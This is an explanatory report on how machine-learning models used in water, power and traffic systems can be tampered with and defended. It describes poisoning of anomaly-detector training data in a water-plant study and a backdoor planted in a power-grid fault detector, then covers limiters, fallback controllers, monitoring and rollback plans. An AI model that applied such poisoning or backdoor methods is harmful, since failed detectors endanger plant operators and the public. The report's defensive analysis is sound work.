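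In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with data from Secure Water Treatment, a research plant. The plant ran for eleven days, and researchers attacked it 36 times during the last four. Some attacks were meant to make tanks overflow or run too low, and others were meant to break pipes or stop filtration (*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, 2025).

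The detectors learned only from records of normal operation and raised an alarm when new readings looked different from those records. In the most damaging tests, the simulated attacker added records of attacks to the normal training data. The attacker could not change the data used to set the alarm threshold and had no access to the finished detector.

Ozbek and colleagues scored each detector with the F1 measure:

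F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of alarms that are correct, and R is the share of attack records that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Attack records missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1 after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM-AE) | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
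| Principal component analysis | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Small changes to the training data made some detectors much less accurate. Adding attack records equal to 1 per cent of the normal data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to 0.34. This detector measures how far a new reading is from similar readings in its training data, so if that data includes an attack, a later attack of the same kind looks normal. Principal component analysis learns the broad pattern of the whole dataset, which a few extra records barely change.

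Three of the eleven detectors missed about 70 per cent or more of the attack records in at least one test. The isolation forest was the most stable detector but missed 42 per cent even with clean data, so stability alone does not make a detector the best choice. Ozbek and colleagues consider two simple methods, principal component analysis and the support vector machine, a good compromise for this dataset. They tested only one plant's data and note that a real attacker might also corrupt the data used to set the threshold.

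The study measured alarms but did not simulate what would happen to the plant afterwards. It therefore left out safeguards such as a float switch, which stops a pump when a tank is full and would still work if the detector failed.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a fault detector for a simulated power network. The attacker had access to the training data, took part in training and could later alter measurements. When the trigger was present, the detector reported faulty voltages as normal. Its accuracy on ordinary data was 84 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a clean detector.

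A detector that is wrong about one case in eight even without tampering could not be a network's only protection. The danger grows if an operator removes older alarms because the new detector seems to replace them. CISA warns that staff who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information that the AI fails to detect.

### Do models add a new route to serious failure?

Some of the evidence suggests that an attacker with access to a plant's systems doesn't need to tamper with a model. The 36 attacks on the research plant used conventional methods. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a simulated attacker who manipulated control and sensor signals to secretly change how a plant added fluoride to drinking water. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), false inputs to an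 unaltered load forecaster disrupted the restoration of a power network.

Saleh and colleagues also found that knowing the model barely helped an attacker. An attacker who knew all the weights but could only exaggerate queues on one road raised the average wait to about 17 seconds, and so did one who knew nothing about the model. The study did not test attackers who could change the weights.

Model tampering may open a new route for attackers who have no access to the plant. A supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's systems months earlier, could affect a utility's decisions through a forecasting model without entering its control network. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* adds that a supplier's update can change how a model behaves without changing the configuration that North American grid rules require utilities to track. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting services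 to utilities, so it has an interest in the problem. But CISA also recommends that operators demand details of the AI in the products they buy, and warns that AI can add new ways to attack a plant, especially over the internet.

Suppliers of ordinary control software have long had similar access, but customers can inspect readable code more easily than a model's weights.

A widely used model could also cause many operators to make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten utilities each have a typical forecast error of 50 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical combined error is

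√10 × 50 ≈ 158 MW

If one backdoor pushes each of the ten forecasts 50 MW in the same direction, the combined error is 500 MW. Reserves based on past errors might not cover it. None of the simulations above included several operators using the same tampered model, so the size of this risk is unknown.

The effect of forced outputs therefore depends mainly on what access the attacker already has. An intruder who already controls a plant's equipment gains concealment and delay from tampering with a model, more than extra power to do damage. A supplier with no other access may be able to affect the plant only through the model. The effect is limited while operators use models mostly for forecasts and inspections, but it would grow if they let models control equipment directly or replace independent alarms.

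## How can operators limit the damage and recover?

An operator can prepare for a tampered model without knowing whether it has one. Limits, protective devices and manual controls restrict what a model's outputs can do to equipment, whatever the attacker changed. To recover, the operator must still have a clean version of the model and be able to identify it.

### Limits on the output

Suppose a model sets the output of a generator. A limiter between the model and the generator's controls can keep the output within a fixed range and restrict how fast it changes. If u is the present output, r the output the model requests and R the largest change the limiter allows in a minute, the output a minute later is

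u′ = u + max(−R, min(R, r − u))

If R is 5 MW and a tampered model sends a command to raise the generator's output from 60 MW to 100 MW, the output would reach 65 MW after one minute and 100 MW only after eight. If staff noticed the rise after three minutes and disconnected the model, the output would stop rising at 75 MW.

R should be at most D/T, where D is the deviation the plant can tolerate and T is the time staff need to respond. For example, a tolerance of 20 MW and a response time of four minutes give a limit of 5 MW a minute. The limiter also slows legitimate changes, so if the grid suddenly needed another 40 MW, the generator would take eight minutes to supply it.

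A rate limit does nothing about a small, steady error. If the model keeps the generator 2 MW above the correct output, the error over a day is

2 MW × 24 hours = 48 MWh

The forced jump would average 20 MW of excess output over eight minutes, which is only about 2.7 MWh of energy. The operator therefore needs an independent measurement alongside the limiter, such as a meter that compares the generator's actual output with the grid operator's schedule. The readings have to reach the control room without passing through the model's software, where an attacker could alter them.

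CISA recommends safe operating bounds for OT devices and expects operators to move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as they gain experience. Anomaly detection can find subtler faults, but an attacker can tamper with a detector that learns from data, so it makes sense to keep the fixed limits as well. A separate device should enforce these limits, with settings that neither the model nor its serving software can change.

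### Protective devices and a second controller

Protective devices react to physical conditions, not to the model's output. Excess pressure in a pipe pushes a relief valve open. At many road junctions, a conflict monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and switches the signals to flashing if conflicting streams of traffic get a green light at the same time. These devices prevent damage and injury, but often by interrupting the service.

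Several safeguards together are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. If a limiter fails in 1 of 100 emergencies and a relief valve independently fails in 1 of 1,000, both fail in 1 of 100,000. If the valve were electronic and one software update could disable both it and the limiter, the two rates could no longer simply be multiplied.

A second, simpler controller, such as the rule-based program the plant used before it had a model, can keep the service running when the model misbehaves. CISA advises operators to have a way to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so.

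The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 per cent, the pump can raise the level by 2 percentage points a minute, and stopping the pump takes three minutes. The simple controller must then take over at

100 − 2 × 3 = 94 per cent

or earlier. The operator has to base this calculation on the fastest the pump can fill the tank, because a hostile model might run it at full speed.

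Operators can also train several models on different datasets and investigate any whose outputs differ significantly from the others, as Australia's cyber security agency and its partners suggest in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026). They add that this takes more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses. An old rule-based controller is usually cheaper to keep, and poisoned training data cannot affect it.

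### One-way data links

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It might have a light source at one end of a cable and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can return. CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. It recommends sending data to business networks one way, through a holding area that staff can audit.

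Placing a model behind an outgoing diode works well for demand forecasting or maintenance, because staff can read the results on a separate screen. It does not work for a model that controls equipment directly, which needs a route back to that equipment. The diode also cannot stop an operator from believing a forced output on the screen, such as a false pump speed, and typing it into the control system.

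The diode also does not keep the plant's data secret, because its purpose is to send data out. CISA warns that a model trained on pressure, flow or voltage readings may retain information about them longer than the plant would.

### Human approval and manual operation

Approval is useful only if the person has time to check the model's advice and has evidence from outside the model to check it against. CISA suggests training staff to use other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, as well as their own senses. An operator might read the tank's own gauge before approving a pump speed that the model recommends.

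Checking every recommendation soon becomes impractical. If a model makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check properly, one person would need ten hours to check them all. The utility could apply small changes automatically and require approval for large ones, but it would then depend on the independent measurement to catch small errors that persist. A person can't approve each decision of a traffic-light model that makes one every few seconds.

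CISA recommends that a model's advice go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It also recommends setting points at which a person has to intervene when AI rewrites control logic.

Staff also need to be able to switch the model off without relying on the model or its supplier. CISA advises operators to specify in their contracts the conditions under which they can disable AI features, and to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

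### Separation of duties

No single person should be able to prepare, approve and install a new version of a model. One engineer might prepare it and another test and approve it, with the installation system accepting only approved versions. The Australian supply-chain guidance recommends a registry of versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. With the signature checks described earlier, this registry would stop an attacker who had stolen one engineer's password from installing a different model.

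The system has to enforce these rules, because someone with the necessary access can ignore a written policy, as reportedly happened with Grok's instructions. People who can change the model should not be able to change the limiter, or one dishonest insider could remove the protection and then exploit its absence.

Separation of duties does little to stop a backdoor that arrives in a supplier's official update, because two honest engineers may both approve a model that passes their tests. A small utility may also have too few specialists to divide the work. It could let the supplier prepare updates and have its own staff approve them, and those staff should at least test each version before deployment.

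Installing a new model should require two people, but in an emergency one person on a night shift should be able to switch the model off. A mistaken shutdown reduces efficiency somewhat if the simple controller works, whereas waiting for a second person to approve it could allow a forced output to continue.

### Monitoring for drift

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data. For example, a water company's demand-forecasting model might drift after a large factory closes. Tampering can also make errors rise gradually, so operators can use the same measurements to look for both.

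CISA gives the example of statistical process control, a set of methods that detect unusual values in a series. One common method keeps a running total S of each hour's error e, minus a small allowance k for normal variation:

S′ = max(0, S + e − k)

The operator investigates when S reaches a chosen level. In the generator example, suppose the allowance is 0.5 MW and the alarm level is 6. A steady error of 2 MW adds 1.5 to S each hour, so the alarm sounds after four hours, when the excess is 8 MWh instead of 48. A second total can track errors in the other direction. A steady error within the 0.5 MW allowance never raises the alarm, though it can amount to as much as 12 MWh a day. A smaller allowance would catch more but cause more false alarms, which CISA warns can distract staff and lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

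After an alarm, the operator has to find the cause. It can load the approved file on a separate machine of the same type, give it the recorded inputs and compare the answers:

- If the answers differ by more than rounding errors can explain, something in the running system has probably changed since approval, such as the weights in memory, the settings or the serving software.
- If the answers match, the model has probably not changed since approval. The cause may be drift, false sensor readings or a backdoor that was already there.

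This comparison needs complete records. CISA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from staff actions. The supply-chain guidance adds that a comparison is invalid if someone has also compromised the reference data. The utility should therefore store its test records where an intruder in the model's systems cannot change them.

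Monitoring errors cannot reveal an inactive backdoor, so the limiter and protective devices have to work the first time it forces an output.

### Return to a known good version

CISA recommends adding malicious activity against AI systems, and ways to bypass or replace them, to existing incident plans. A plan for a tampered model could have six steps:

1. Staff switch the process to the simple controller or to manual operation.
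2. They isolate the model's server and save its memory and logs before anyone restarts it. A restart may remove a change in memory, but it also destroys the evidence.
3. Investigators work out what the attacker changed and when.
4. Engineers restore a version from before that time, including the settings, the serving software and any compiled files.
5. They test it away from the live plant, then run it beside the simple controller without letting it control anything.
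6. The operator returns control to the model in stages, after it has replaced any stolen passwords and closed the route the attacker used.

The third step is often the hardest. Suppose a utility keeps a backup for each of the last 30 days, and an attacker put a backdoor in the model 45 days ago. All 30 backups contain the backdoor, so restoring any of them would bring it back.

Longer records help the utility find out when the tampering began. If the attacker changed the stored file, a list of daily hashes kept on another system would show the day the hash changed without an approved update. If the utility recorded the input that led to the forced output, it can also test older versions with that input. With 365 daily versions, it can start in the middle and halve the range each time, finding the first bad version in at most nine tests. This works only if every later version has the same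 backdoor and the test reproduces the conditions that activated it, including the hardware.

Neither method helps if the supplier delivered the model with the backdoor in it, because the utility never had a clean version. It would have to keep using the simple controller until it could get a model from another source or train a new one.

Retraining can bring the problem back if the new model learns from records made during the weeks of tampering, which show how the plant ran under false outputs. The operator should leave those records out or correct them, which again requires knowing when the tampering began. An older model may also be less accurate or have a flaw that a later version fixed, so the operator may want to set tighter limits until it has a better model.

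### What the safeguards cost

A second controller needs equipment, maintenance and testing. If it costs C a year and would prevent a share s of the losses from a failure that costs L, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of such a failure is at least

p = C / (s × L)

For example, a controller that costs 100,000 dollars a year and prevents 80 per cent of a 5-million-dollar loss breaks even if the yearly probability of that loss is 2.5 per cent. Nobody has good data on how often attackers tamper with infrastructure models, so an operator cannot estimate this probability for tampering alone. But the same controller is useful when the model drifts, its server breaks down or a supplier's update goes wrong. The relevant probability therefore covers these failures as well as tampering, which makes the expense easier to justify.

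The cost of keeping manual skills is easier to estimate, although CISA, which warns about losing them, does not measure how fast they fade. A plant could run without the model one day in every 30. If the model normally saves 3 per cent of the plant's energy, this would reduce the average saving by about 0.1 percentage points, and the plant would also have to pay for extra staff on those days. Running without the model would also test whether the simple controller and the off switch still work.

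Operators can save money by matching safeguards to how a model is used. A model that only generates suggestions for when to service a pump may need little more than a person to read them, but one that changes water pressure needs limits, protective devices and a tested replacement.

### What official documents require

CISA published the main guidance from the United States and its partners on 3 December 2025, with a disclaimer that following its principles is voluntary. CISA also notes that current international AI standards are mostly for office and business systems, so a plant operator cannot simply follow one of those instead.

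Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), worked with agencies from seven other countries to expand an earlier publication into the supply-chain guidance. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists it under 13 March 2026 in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. The guidance offers general advice and leaves each organisation to choose its own priorities. On 30 April, the NSA (2026) joined the Australians and others in publishing separate guidance on AI agents, which matters to utilities that let models act on their own.

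NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is a preliminary draft that was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. AlgeriaTech News reports that in April NIST released a concept note for a separate profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The Cyber AI Profile is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use it to judge whether a company has taken reasonable care.

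Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require developers to make high-risk AI systems resilient to errors and to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, developers must include measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require a second controller. The Act's own explanation gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it goes outside set boundaries (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*).

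These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a product under certain other EU safety laws | From 2 August 2028 |
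| System already on the market before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Such an older system, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The exemption for older systems covers the type of system, not just the units already sold. A supplier that first sold a water-pressure system in November 2027 could therefore sell new units to a private company in 2029 without meeting Article 15, provided the design had not changed significantly.

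The July amendment also lets some suppliers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. They must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, which must offer a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

Many of the models that utilities use today would not count as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which refers to those guidelines, gives these examples:

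| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | A model that adjusts traffic lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly change the signals |
| Water | A pressure sensor in the drinking-water network | No example given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Forecasts of demand or grid imbalances, and early warnings of outages |

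The Commission acknowledges that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances can affect grid stability, but it excludes systems that make such forecasts from the high-risk category because it finds no direct link between them and potential harm. It excludes demand forecasters because other systems handle the core safety functions. That reason would no longer apply if an operator removed those other systems and relied on the forecaster, which might then become high-risk because the amended Act also covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A utility that wants Article 15's protections for an ordinary demand forecaster has to write them into its contract with the supplier.
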